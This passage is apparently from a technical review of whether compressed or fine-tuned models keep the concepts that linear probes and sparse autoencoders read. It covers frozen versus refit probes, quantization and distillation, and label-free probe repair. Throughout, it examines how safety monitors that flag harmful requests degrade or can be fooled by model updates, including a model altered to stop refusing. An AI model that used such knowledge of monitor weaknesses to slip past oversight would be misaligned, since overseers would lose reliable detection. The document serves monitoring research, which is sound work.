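KL ≈ ‖u − u′‖² / (2kT²)

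This is the squared logit distance times a constant. The approximation holds only if T is much larger than the logits. On SUB, the KL students' logits differed from the teacher's by about 65 per label (373 divided by √33), so T would probably have to be in the hundreds. Common settings are far lower, and Nielsen and colleagues used the plain KL divergence, where T is 1.

### Collapse within a species

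A student could have lost the concept and still told the species apart. Classifiers trained for a long time with cross-entropy tend to give all images of a class almost the same last hidden state, which Papyan, Han and Donoho called neural collapse in 2020. KL distillation from a confident teacher is almost the same task as ordinary classification, because the teacher gives one species a probability near 1 and the others a probability near 0. If a student's hidden states collapsed to 33 points, one per species, they would carry no information about the altered feature.

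Logit losses discourage this collapse. Suppose two pictures show the same species with different breast colours, and the teacher's logit for some very unlikely species is 5 higher for one picture than for the other. Ignoring this difference barely changes the KL divergence. But a collapsed student gives both pictures the same logit, so it is off by at least 2.5 on one of them, and the squared logit loss penalizes that error.

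SUB is also a dataset where collapse doesn't hurt a student's performance, because the altered feature varies within a species and isn't needed to name the species. The KL students' failure therefore doesn't refute the view that good performance preserves concepts, since that view covers only concepts that improve the outputs. But the failure is a warning for anyone who uses probes as monitors, because the monitored concept may be one that the student's task doesn't require.

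A nonlinear probe could help distinguish collapse from scrambling, because it might recover the concept from a scrambled student but never from a fully collapsed one. Another test would compare how much hidden states vary within and between species, for both the teacher and the student.

The KL students may also have kept the concept in their intermediate layer of 1,024 units, where a probe might have found it. Their input contained the information, because they received the same 768 numbers from DINOv2 as the teacher, which needed only a shallow network to extract the concept. The experiment shows only that the students' final 10 numbers lacked the concept in linear form. Most monitors of language models read earlier layers, where this kind of collapse may be weaker.

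### Synthetic points and photographs

Nielsen and colleagues ran the same comparison on two other datasets but did not probe for concepts. Synth consists of points in a plane, divided into seven classes arranged along spirals, and the networks' last hidden state had two numbers. CIFAR-100 consists of small photographs in 100 classes, and the last hidden state had 50 numbers. The CIFAR-100 teacher was a ResNet-50 and the students were ResNet-18s. This was the only one of the three main comparisons in which the student was smaller than its teacher.

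| Dataset | Student's loss | Accuracy | KL from teacher | Logit distance | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synth | KL | 0.999 | 0.0457 | 77.0 | 0.580 |
| Synth | Absolute logit difference | 0.999 | 0.0060 | 2.9 | 0.999 |
| Synth | Squared logit distance | 0.999 | 0.0017 | 3.2 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | KL | 0.480 | 1.29 | 23.5 | 0.515 |
| CIFAR-100 | Absolute logit difference | 0.492 | 1.33 | 17.0 | 0.767 |
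| CIFAR-100 | Squared logit distance | 0.493 | 1.32 | 17.1 | 0.763 |

Synth comes closest to the situation in the theorems. The KL students had nearly perfect accuracy and a fairly small KL divergence from the teacher, but their classes were arranged differently. In one example, class 1 was next to classes 2 and 6 in both the teacher and a logit student, but had other neighbours in the KL student. So KL training can shuffle classes, at least in two dimensions. Even on Synth, the logit students ended with a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the KL students did.

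The mean CCA of 0.58 overstates the KL students' similarity to their teacher. If every class forms a tight cluster, all classes are equally common, and a student arranges its clusters at random, the squared correlations average m/(k − 1), where m is the width and k is the number of classes. For Synth this gives 2/6, or a mean CCA of at most 0.58. The KL students were therefore about as similar to the teacher as a network that had learned the classes but nothing about how the teacher arranges them. For SUB the same calculation gives at most 0.56, and less if pictures vary within a species, so the KL students' 0.417 is also weak evidence of any shared structure.

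In the fairest comparison, on CIFAR-100, the KL students were slightly closer to the teacher in KL than the logit students, but their mean CCA was much lower. This supports the claim that a low KL divergence is a poor guide to linear similarity. However, none of the students imitated the teacher well. A KL divergence of 1.3 is large, and the students classified 48–49% of the photographs correctly, compared with 54% for the teacher. It is also unclear what the difference in mean CCA would mean for a probe. CIFAR-100 groups its classes into 20 broader categories, such as flowers and large carnivores, which would have been natural concepts to test.

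The similarity measures also gave conflicting results on CIFAR-100. The two kinds of logit student had almost the same logit distance and mean CCA, but d_rep, which treats hidden states and output vectors together, was 4.56 for the absolute loss and 0.66 for the squared loss. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that the absolute loss may have made the output vectors closer to linearly dependent, which would inflate d_rep.

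None of the three experiments includes a student trained only on the true labels. Such a student would show how much of the teacher's structure any network would learn from the same data, and therefore how much KL distillation adds.

### Narrower students

Nielsen and colleagues tested how compression affects these results by varying the width of the SUB students from 2 to 10 while keeping the teacher's width at 10. They used one teacher and five students for each setting.

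The KL students needed only three numbers to match the teacher's species accuracy. Their concept accuracy was poor at every width and hardly improved as width increased. Since a student of width 10 had seven more numbers than it needed for species, this fits the explanation that KL training did not favor encoding the concept.

The logit students improved on the concept as their width increased, but they matched the teacher's species accuracy only at widths of six or more. Training on logits pushes a student to reproduce the directions in which the teacher's logits vary most, and some of these may reflect the altered feature rather than the species. A developer who wants a very narrow student may therefore have to choose between accuracy on the main task and keeping the teacher's other concepts.

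### What KL students inherit

Other distillation experiments suggest that KL training does not usually cause near-total loss. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared distilled image classifiers with independent ones of the same design, trained without a teacher. One teacher, trained on photographs with randomly altered colours, gave the same answer for the original and altered versions of a photograph 92.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for an independent student. A student distilled from this teacher with KL reached 82.1%, about halfway between the two, although its own training included no altered colours. Distilled students scored considerably lower when their teacher had not been trained on altered colours either, so the effect came from the teacher.

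Students also inherited some of their teachers' weaknesses. Ojha and colleagues made small changes to images to fool a ResNet-50 teacher. The images that succeeded also fooled distilled ResNet-18 students 48–52% of the time, compared with 44.2% for a ResNet-18 trained independently. But when the teacher was a transformer and the student a convolutional network, distillation made little difference to how often images that fooled the teacher also fooled the student.

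Ojha and colleagues suggest that a teacher's probabilities indicate how far an image lies from the boundaries between classes, so a student that copies them ends up with similar boundaries. This may explain why their students inherited so much while the SUB students lost the concept. They used ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, many of them similar, and a teacher that splits its probability between two dog breeds gives the student much more information than a very confident teacher does.

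These experiments measured behaviour, so they don't show that a probe would work on the student. Inheriting a teacher's behaviour could make some concepts harder to read. For example, a student that learns to ignore changes in colour may be less likely to represent the colour of a bird's crest. Sarkar and Deka tested probing directly, and their refit probe for French still worked on their narrowest student.

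### Shortcuts in the distillation data

A student can also miss a teacher's concept because the training examples offer an easier way to get the same outputs. Wu and colleagues showed this with strings of bits. Their teacher learned to determine whether a selected group of bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The strings used for distillation also contained a smaller group of bits that followed an easier version of this rule, and the researchers varied how often the two answers matched.

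If the two answers always matched, the student never learned the hard rule, even though it was the only rule the teacher had learned. If the answers differed on some examples, the student learned the hard rule, but more slowly when such examples were rare. Small fully connected networks and transformers gave the same result.

This failure doesn't involve unlikely labels, so switching to a logit loss would not necessarily prevent it. A student that uses the shortcut could match the teacher's logits on every training example and still lack the distinction behind them. The remedy is to distil on more varied data, including examples where the concept matters and no easier cue gives the answer.

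Wu and colleagues also tried a contrastive loss, which trains the student's last hidden state to carry the same information as the teacher's. In an experiment with images, it reduced the students' reliance on misleading cues, such as the position of a box of random pixels, and brought their outputs closer to the teacher's than the other losses did. But students trained with it learned slowly, and their accuracy was about 40% lower at the end of training. Wu and colleagues warn that such effects vary between datasets.

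### Training students on the output of probes

A teacher's hidden states sometimes contain information that its outputs don't reveal. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, Brown and Russell (2026) gave the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct algebra problems with five possible answers. The model chose the right answer 44.7% of the time. A linear probe on the hidden states of all 28 layers got 50.6%, and a small neural-network probe got 50.3%. A student that copies only the model's outputs can't learn from this extra information.

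They therefore trained students to match the probe's probabilities instead of the model's. The students were DeBERTa models with 86 million parameters, and the comparison covered four multiple-choice benchmarks:

| What the student learned from | Algebra | Science, hard | Science, easy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 29.3 | 52.3 | 73.5 | 31.8 |
| Teacher's output probabilities | 26.6 | 50.9 | 74.4 | 24.5 |
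| Teacher's hidden states | 27.4 | 38.6 | 69.7 | 29.6 |
| Neural-network probe's probabilities | 29.4 | 50.1 | 75.1 | 30.7 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers. Brown and Russell call the second method "Logit-KD", but it uses KL divergence, not the logit distance.

Students distilled from the probe averaged 46.3%, 2.2 points higher than students distilled from the teacher's outputs. Brown and Russell write that their method matches or beats ordinary training on correct answers across all four benchmarks, but it scored lower on two of them and slightly lower on average. The probe was also trained on correct answers, so part of its advantage over the teacher may come from fitting the benchmark rather than from information inside the teacher that is missing from its outputs.

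The student's calibration improved more clearly. On the algebra problems, the teacher's average confidence in its answer was 74.5%, far above its accuracy. Students that learned from the teacher's outputs had an average confidence of 48% and an accuracy of 26.6%. Students that learned from the probe were much less overconfident, with an average confidence of 35.5% and an accuracy of 29.4%.

Brown and Russell measured the students' accuracy and calibration but did not probe their hidden states. A separate probe is hardly necessary for the concept that the students learned to predict, because each student's final step is a linear classifier. The student's accuracy therefore already measures how well a linear classifier can read the concept from that step's input vector. A developer could use the same idea to protect a monitor by adding an extra output to the student and training it to match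 the teacher's probe for harmful requests.

That would protect only the concepts someone had chosen in advance, and the student might learn them from the same shortcuts as the probe. On SUB, the logit losses kept about 80% of the teacher's lead on a concept without using any labels for it. If these losses also work for language models, they would be more useful to an auditor who doesn't yet know which concepts will matter.

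## Whether a concept must keep its direction or only stay recoverable

In the bird experiment, refit probes showed that the students trained on logits had kept most of the concept, but the teacher's probe would have failed on all of them. Whether those students preserved the concept depends on whether it must keep its direction or only stay recoverable.

The refit test shows whether the concept is still linearly present in the hidden states, and the frozen test shows whether an existing probe can still read it. The frozen test is harder to pass, because any model that passes it also passes the refit test, since the frozen probe already reads the concept linearly from the new hidden states.

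### What a rotation does to each probe

In the earlier example, French texts lay near (1, 0) and all others near (−1, 0), and a quarter turn of the hidden states reduced the frozen probe to chance while a refit probe still classified perfectly. After a rotation by any angle θ, the French texts lie near (cos θ, sin θ). The frozen probe still uses only the first coordinate, so the gap between its average scores for French and other texts shrinks from 2 to 2 cos θ. Refitting turns the probe's weights by θ as well and recovers the full gap.

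The loss of accuracy also depends on how widely the texts scatter. If they scatter around each centre with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction, both probes start at 97.7% accuracy. The frozen probe falls to 95.8% after a rotation of 30 degrees, 84.1% after 60 degrees and 50% after 90 degrees, and beyond that it does worse than guessing. The refit probe stays at 97.7% throughout. A frozen probe can still score well after a moderate rotation, so a good score doesn't prove that the direction stayed the same.

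In real models too, a concept's direction can change without much loss of separation. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a Gemma model altered to stop it refusing requests. Harmful and harmless prompts were still about as far apart in its hidden states as before, but the direction between them had rotated.

In a wide network, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. At a width of 4,096, the typical cosine between them is about 0.016, so a frozen probe should be useless on a separately trained network. Bakker and Louizos (2026) tested this in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* by moving probes for trivia questions between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and number of layers. The probes performed at chance. A student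 that starts from random weights is in much the same position, whereas a quantized model starts from the original's weights, so there is no particular reason to expect its directions to rotate.

### Frozen probes after twelve kinds of update

Duan tested frozen probes on two models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for four concepts: harmful requests, personal data, high-stakes situations and "refusal-compliance", which separates unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them. Each concept had up to 1,000 prompts. Duan took hidden states from six layers and trained five probes per layer on different samples of the training prompts.

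Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization. The other seven were fine-tuning, which is not compression and serves here as a contrast. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices to add to them. Three LoRA adapters taught general instruction-following, safe refusals and the removal of personal data. Three more updates merged these adapters into the weights, and the last, QLoRA, put a safety adapter on a 4-bit model. Three of the quantized versions were available only for Qwen, which left 2,520 combinations ("cells") of model, concept, update, layer and training sample.

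| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Drop of 0.05 or more | AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit and 4-bit (bitsandbytes) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ and AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

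Quantization caused a drop of 0.05 or more in only 16 of 840 cells (1.9%). Duan's 95% confidence interval of 1.2–3.1% is probably too narrow, because the 840 cells come from just 28 combinations of model, concept and quantization method, and cells within a combination share their test prompts. Still, the contrast with fine-tuning is far too large for this dependence between cells to explain, and it held when Duan varied the threshold between 0.03 and 0.07.

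Drops of 0.05 or more occurred in 57.1% of cells for personal data, 35.9% for harmful requests, 21.0% for high-stakes situations and 7.9% for refusal-compliance. These figures pool all twelve updates, and 752 of the 768 large drops came from fine-tuning, so they are weak evidence about compression. Even if all 16 drops under quantization had fallen on personal data, they would make up only 7.6% of that concept's 210 quantization cells. Duan suggests that personal data is a narrow concept that lies in directions with little variance, and notes that some of the fine-tuning directly retrained how the models handle it. All four concepts are broader than the features that sparse autoencoders extract, and quantization can damage those features while perplexity stays stable.

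AUC can understate the harm to a monitor, which usually has to keep false alarms rare. For high-stakes situations, the median AUC fell by only 0.014 across all updates, but the share of true cases caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by a median of 0.117. AUC also doesn't change when all the scores shift by a constant. If quantization moves every hidden state by the same amount, the ranking of texts stays the same, but a monitor with a fixed threshold may flag too many or too few of them.

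Duan attributes the result to the fact that quantization aims to preserve a model's outputs, while fine-tuning doesn't. That can't be the whole explanation, since models with the same outputs can have very different hidden states. A simpler reason is that rounding leaves every weight close to its old value. In *ApexQuant*, Fristrup, Pandey and Kariryaa (2026) found that their rounding changed an image network's weights by about 10% at 4 bits and 34% at 2 bits, in root-mean-square terms.

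If this is right, the good results for quantization should not extend to compression that involves further training. Duan's study includes no distilled or pruned models. QLoRA had the highest rate of large drops, but its rate is not directly comparable with LoRA's, because the LoRA figures average over three kinds of adapter and QLoRA used only the safety one. Tsatsos's finding that probes transferred from base models to DeepSeek's R1 distilled models despite a rotation is somewhat reassuring. But DeepSeek made those students by fine-tuning existing models of the same width, so the students inherited most of their hidden-state geometry from those models.

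### Where quantization does more damage

Bakker and Louizos ran a similar test with XSTest, the benchmark Duan used for the most stable concept. On Qwen2.5-7B, 8-bit and 4-bit quantization lowered the frozen probes' AUC by only 0.2–0.3 percentage points. On the 3-billion-parameter version, AUC fell by 2.3 and 3.6 points, mostly in a single layer. Fine-tuning for refusals lowered AUC by between 4.8 and 9.8 points across the two models.

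Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, also found that one small model was more fragile. They estimated which vocabulary tokens each hidden state made the model more likely to produce, and counted how many of the top 100 were on a fixed list of words about refusal, risk and illegality. They used this count, rather than a trained probe, to separate dangerous prompts from harmless but alarming ones, with an AUC of about 0.97 in four of the six models. Quantizing to 8 bits changed the AUC by at most about 0.01 in any model. Quantizing to 4 bits lowered it by 0.041 in Qwen3-1.7B, from 0.895, but by less than 0.01 in the two larger standard Qwen3 models.

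A refit probe's accuracy can stay flat after quantization even when the outputs of an existing classifier change considerably. Fristrup and colleagues quantized Clay, a network for satellite images, and refit a land-use classifier on its hidden states. Accuracy was 96.30% at full precision and 96.00% at about 2 bits, a difference smaller than the standard error of 0.43 points. But the output probabilities of a classifier they left frozen diverged from the originals by a KL of 0.224 at about 2 bits, compared with 0.010 at 4 bits. In a network for pathology slides, the refit probe's accuracy fell from 87.81% to 85.34%, and the KL reached 0.641. KL doesn't count errors, so these figures don't show how many more mistakes the frozen classifiers made.

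Some studies train probes only on the compressed model. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, probes for false statements were at least 80% accurate on every natural-language benchmark. This shows that the concept is recoverable after quantization, but measuring how much of it survived would also require the probe accuracy on the original model.

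### Repairing a frozen probe without labels

When Duan refit the probes on the updated models in 42 cells, they recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost performance. Fine-tuning had mostly moved the concepts rather than erased them. Refitting takes labelled examples, though, so Duan also tried a repair that needs none:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the base model and the updated model, and record both hidden states for each prompt.
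2. Fit a matrix A that turns the updated hidden state f′(x) back into the base one, so that A f′(x) ≈ f(x).
3. Apply the frozen probe to A f′(x).

One matrix serves every probe at that layer. Duan tried this on 216 cells. In 105 of them the probe had not degraded enough to need repair, and the matrix repaired the probe in the other 111. A repair only had to recover half of the lost AUC, which is a lenient standard, but the scores are convincing. The personal-data probe had lost 0.13–0.15 AUC, and the repair brought it back to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 on the base model. Random rotations and matrices fitted to mismatched pairs made the probes much worse, so the improvement came from a real correspondence between the two models.

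If the frozen probe has weights w, its score after the repair is

wᵀA f′(x) = (Aᵀw)ᵀf′(x)

The repaired probe is an ordinary linear probe with weights Aᵀw on the updated model, so a successful repair proves that the concept is still linearly recoverable. Because the matrix was fitted without any information about the concept, success also shows that the concept has kept its place relative to everything else in the hidden state, which a refit probe can't show.

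### Students of a different width

The same repair could make a frozen probe fit a narrower student, because the matrix A doesn't have to be square. For Sarkar and Deka's narrowest student, A would be a 1,024 × 128 matrix that maps the student's hidden states into the teacher's space. Aᵀw would then be a probe with 128 weights.

If the experimenter fits A by ordinary least squares, translating the student's whole hidden state and then applying the teacher's probe gives exactly the same result as a regression that predicts the teacher's probe score directly from the student's hidden state. So for a given concept, the translation amounts to refitting the probe with the teacher's scores in place of human labels, and it has the same weaknesses as a refit probe. A student that encodes little more than which words the text contains could pass if those words predict the teacher's score. Fitting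 the same kind of matrix to an unrelated network of the student's width would show how much of the success comes from the student's relationship with the teacher.

Relative representations avoid fitting a map. They come from Moschella and colleagues (2023), and Bakker and Louizos applied them to probes. The idea is to describe each input by how similar its hidden state is to those of a fixed set of examples, called anchors:

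r(x) = [angle(f(x), f(a₁)), …, angle(f(x), f(a_k))]

With 300 anchors, each input becomes 300 numbers whatever the model's width, so a probe trained on one model's angles can run on another's. Rotating or uniformly rescaling all the hidden states leaves the angles unchanged, but stretching one axis changes them. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart, but only 5.7 degrees apart after a tenfold stretch of the first axis. The stretch would not affect a refit probe, so this test is stricter than refitting.

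Bakker and Louizos joined the hidden states of all layers into one long vector before computing the angles, so they didn't have to match layers between models. They then moved frozen probes between separately trained models, choosing each source probe by its performance on models other than the target. Across four kinds of task, these probes kept 85% to 99% of the above-chance AUC of a probe trained on the target's own angles. Ordinary probes had failed completely when moved between Llama and Mistral, and the success of the angle-based probes means that much of that failure was due to incompatible coordinates.

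Some probes failed to transfer even though the concept was present in the new model. A probe trained on another model to predict whether a solution to a maths problem would be correct had an AUC of 52.4% on GPT-OSS-20B, close to guessing, whereas one trained on GPT-OSS-20B reached 78.7%. On Llama-3.2-3B, every probe from another model was near chance at identifying the correct answer to two-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. A probe trained on Llama-3.2-3B did well.

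The second failure is especially relevant because Meta made Llama-3.2-3B partly by pruning Llama-3.1-8B and distilling from larger Llama models, and a probe from Llama-3.1-8B was among those that failed. This is only one concept on one dataset, and Llama-3.2-3B was also the least accurate model on those questions. But Bakker and Louizos found more generally that transfer into weak models is unreliable. A probe for correct answers on MMLU moved from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to a 70-billion one with an AUC of 94.8%, close to the 96.0% of a probe trained on the large model. In the other direction, which is the one that compression takes, it was near chance. (The small model's own probe reached only 68.2%, so there was less to find.)

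Anchors can also protect probes when the width stays the same. On the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary probes lost 3.6 points, while anchored probes that combined six layers lost 0.3. Combining layers seems to matter more than anchoring, because single-layer anchored probes lost 2.6 points on the same model and often did worse than ordinary probes on the 7-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning. Bakker and Louizos also recomputed the anchors' hidden states with the fine-tuned model. This would have restored the original angles exactly if fine-tuning had simply rotated all the hidden states together. It helped in some settings and hurt in others, so fine-tuning did more than rotate them.

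### When accuracy stays the same but verdicts change

Two probes can both be 90% accurate and disagree on a fifth of all texts, if each is wrong on a different tenth. For a yes-or-no concept, let l be the share of texts that only the original model's probe gets right, and g the share that only the compressed model's probe gets right. Then

change in accuracy = g − l
share of verdicts that flip = g + l

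Gains and losses cancel out in overall accuracy, but both reduce per-example agreement, the share of texts with the same verdict. Agreement is therefore the stricter measure. Perfect agreement guarantees equal accuracy, but accuracy can stay equal even when the verdicts on individual texts change.

*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about the answers of quantized models. If the original and quantized models are both 60% accurate, they could both answer correctly anywhere from 20% to 60% of the questions. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026), storing weights at 4 bits lowered accuracy on six benchmarks by an average of only 0.43 points but changed the model's most likely next token in 8.3–12.7% of cases.

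*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, September 2026) shows how much accuracy can miss about probes. Khatri ran three models with different batch sizes (the number of inputs the hardware processes together) and in 32-bit or 16-bit arithmetic, without quantizing the weights to low precision. These variations change the hidden states only through rounding. He then applied the same frozen sentiment and spam probes to each version.

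| Hidden state the probe used | Average change in accuracy (points) | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.04 | 0.08% |
| 5th generated token | 0.18 | 0.87% |
| 10th generated token | 0.23 | 1.64% |
| 20th generated token | 0.31 | 2.76% |

By the twentieth generated token, accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of nine. Most of the changes occurred because the two runs had generated different text. About 0.15% of verdicts changed where the generated tokens matched, compared with 12.9% where they differed.

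A compressed model's text will diverge much faster. If each token had an independent one-in-ten chance of changing, two models would write the same first 20 tokens only 12% of the time. To measure what compression did to the hidden states, an experimenter should therefore give both models identical text. Someone monitoring a model's responses also needs to know what happens when each model writes its own text. In a small check by Duan, frozen probes lost 0.082 AUC on responses and 0.030 on prompts.

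Raw agreement can look impressive when a concept is rare. Two monitors that each flag a random 1% of texts agree 98% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the two random monitors. In Khatri's experiment it was still 0.94 at the twentieth token. The changed verdicts were balanced between the two classes and AUC hardly moved, which suggests that most of the changes affected texts close to the probe's boundary. Changing a few per cent of verdicts may therefore be harmless when the monitor only counts how often a concept occurs, but not when it blocks messages, because some people would have messages newly blocked.

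Agreement between refit probes is harder to interpret, because two probes trained on different samples from the same model would also disagree somewhat. An experimenter can first measure this disagreement on the original model and use it as a baseline. Agreement is also higher when the new probe repeats the original probe's mistakes, so where labels exist, it helps to report g and l separately.

### Which test deserves the name "preservation"

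The best argument for the refit test is that a concept's direction is partly a convention. Han's rotation argument shows that the direction can change while the model's outputs stay the same, and it would be odd to say that such a model had lost its concept of French. Mean CCA is invariant to such changes for the same reason. A student trained from random weights will almost certainly fail the frozen test however well it has learned the concept, so the test is almost meaningless there.

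A refit probe, however, can learn any cue that predicts the labels. Suppose the original model's probe responds to harmful intent, and compression destroys that information but leaves the hidden states sensitive to alarming words. A refit probe might score nearly as well by using the words, and the experimenter would report that the concept had survived. A frozen probe can't learn a new cue, so its success is better evidence that the same distinction is still there. A frozen probe is also the relevant test for anyone already using a monitor, because information that the monitor can no longer detect is of no use to them.

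A claim that a concept was preserved should therefore name the test behind it.

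## Whether broad concepts survive while fine-grained features are lost

Any claim of preservation also depends on which concepts the experimenter chose to probe. Most compression tests use broad ones, such as French, spam or harmful requests. A language model must also represent much finer distinctions, such as whether a word is a surname or a quotation is still open. Sarkar and Deka argue that a narrow student keeps the broad concepts and loses most of the fine ones. They estimate that the student on which a French probe still scored 98.9% had room for only 12% of its teacher's features.

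If compression preserves broad concepts but loses fine-grained features, the usual probes are a very weak test of it. The idea is plausible, but Sarkar and Deka did not check whether their student models had lost the fine-grained features. Studies that track individual features in quantized and pruned models suggest that weak features degrade most, and that rare features may survive better than common ones.

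### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A hidden state of width 1,024 can hold only 1,024 features if their directions are all at right angles to each other. Networks appear to hold many more by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. This works as long as few features are active at once. For example, three features can share a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, at strength 1, the hidden state's dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative values to zero recovers the correct strengths. If the first two are both active at strength 1, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features are still detectable but at half their true strength.

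A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that tries to undo the overlap. It turns a hidden state h into a much longer list z, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds h from that list:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b), h ≈ W_dec z

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training penalizes the reconstruction error. The original design also penalizes the total size of z, which keeps most of its entries at zero. Each entry is an SAE feature, and people work out what it responds to by reading the texts on which it is largest. Because training uses no labels, an SAE can find distinctions that nobody thought to probe for.

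SAE features depend on the SAE as well as the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with some weights frozen at random values scored only about 2–5% lower than fully trained ones at detecting labelled concepts from a few features. A count of surviving SAE features is therefore a rough measure of what a model has kept.

### The minimum-width bound

Sarkar and Deka take their estimate from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If each feature is inactive a share α of the time, a hidden state of width d holds at most d · g(α) features, where

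g(α) = 1 / ((1 − α) · ln(1 / (1 − α)))

Features that are inactive 90% of the time give g = 4.3, and those inactive 99.9% of the time give g = 145.

The estimate of α comes from SAEs with 32,768 features trained on Pythia-410M. At layer 12, 28,665 features fired more than once per 100,000 tokens, and an average token activated 218 of them. That gives α = 0.9924 and g ≈ 27, so the features need a width of about 1,065, slightly more than the teacher's 1,024. A student of width 128 has room for 3,446 features.

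The theorem says that the features left over set a minimum for the student's loss:

L*(d) = Σ I_i · E[x_i²], summed over the features that don't fit

I_i is the importance of feature i and E[x_i²] its average squared activation. The proof needs three assumptions:

1. The teacher's features are sparse.
2. The student gives its room to the most important features first.
3. The hidden layer is the main bottleneck, so later layers can't recover what it loses.

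The sharp cutoff comes from the second assumption, which is open to doubt. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) studied toy networks with strong superposition. These networks represented every feature, and missing features explained almost none of the loss. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes the alternative account, in which the loss comes from overlap between feature directions and is roughly proportional to 1/width. On that account, a narrow student would blur all its features slightly instead of dropping 88% of them.

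The 88% also depends heavily on a setting of the SAE. Substituting the definition of α into the formula gives

share of features that fit = d / (L₀ · ln(F / L₀))

where F is the number of features and L₀ is the number active on an average token. The experimenter influences L₀ through the strength of the sparsity penalty. With the same F and an L₀ of 20 instead of 218, the narrowest student would lose 12% of the features, not 88%. For layer 8, Sarkar and Deka give two values of L₀, about 7,400 in the text and 235 in a table. The first would put the critical width at about 10,600 and the second puts it at 1,147.

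### Five students of Pythia-410M

Sarkar and Deka then distilled the model into five students with the teacher's depth and vocabulary, using KL divergence at a temperature of 2.

| Width | Parameters | Features that fit, by the formula | KL from teacher, per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 18 million | 3,446 (12%) | 1.320 |
| 256 | 45 million | 6,892 (24%) | 1.008 |
| 512 | 127 million | 13,784 (48%) | 0.733 |
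| 768 | 247 million | 20,676 (72%) | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 405 million | 27,568 (96%) | 0.586 |

Narrower students did worse, as the theorem and almost any other theory would predict. The student in the last row was as wide and as deep as its teacher and could in principle have copied it exactly, but it stopped at 0.586. Sarkar and Deka call this an architectural baseline, but incomplete training more likely explains it. The students saw about half a billion tokens, compared with roughly 300 billion for the teacher, and another 10,000 training steps lowered the narrowest student's loss by 2.8%.

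With a baseline added, the formula fits the five losses well (R² = 0.993). But Sarkar and Deka also report a power law in width alone, 11.6 · d^(−0.47) + 0.13, that fits slightly better (R² = 0.998) without using features at all. The first curve levels off at a loss of about 0.62 and the second at about 0.13. These fits to five data points can't show that dropped features caused the loss.

### What the six probes can show

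For the probing test, Sarkar and Deka refit probes for six topics and styles on three of the students. These are the results for the narrowest, with 95% margins that treat the two scores as independent samples of 800 texts:

| Concept | Teacher (%) | Width 128 (%) | Change | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 74.0 | 75.0 | +1.0 | ±4.3 |
| French | 99.4 | 98.9 | −0.5 | ±0.9 |
| Code | 84.0 | 86.9 | +2.9 | ±3.5 |
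| Sports | 96.5 | 94.1 | −2.4 | ±2.1 |
| Legal text | 97.8 | 97.4 | −0.4 | ±1.5 |
| Medical text | 97.6 | 97.1 | −0.5 | ±1.6 |

The scores changed by about 1.3 points on average, ignoring direction, and the gains and losses cancel almost exactly. Only the drop for sports exceeds its margin of error, and with six comparisons, the chance of at least one doing that by luck is about one in four. Sarkar and Deka attribute the gain for code and the loss for sports to the student reallocating its capacity, but sampling error explains both about as well.

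They overstate how hard the test was. They describe the narrowest student as 81 times smaller than the teacher, but their parameter counts give a factor of about 22. They also report no text-only or untrained baseline, although word choice alone is probably enough to identify French, code and legal text.

Sarkar and Deka suggest that the scores stay stable because hundreds of SAE features support each broad domain, so enough survive. The arithmetic supports this explanation. If 300 features responded to French and each had a 12% chance of surviving, about 36 would remain and the chance of losing all of them would be negligible, whereas a concept that rested on a single feature would have an 88% chance of disappearing. But they computed the 12% from the formula and trained no SAE on any student, so the probe scores would also fit a student that had lost very little. They acknowledge that their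 probes are coarse and that individual features still need checking.

### SAE features in quantized models

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, did check individual features in quantized models. He fed the same tokens to the original and the quantized model and passed both sets of hidden states through one SAE, without retraining it. He then computed the correlation between each feature's activations in the two models. Features with a correlation above 0.9 "survived", those between 0.5 and 0.9 were "degraded", and those below 0.5 were "damaged".

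| Bits | Gemma-2-2B: perplexity | Survived (%) | Damaged (%) | Pythia-70M: perplexity | Survived (%) | Damaged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1 | 0 | +1.0% | 98.3 | 0 |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3 | 0 | +2.3% | 86.3 | 0 |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3 | 0 | +14.7% | 62.4 | 1.0 |
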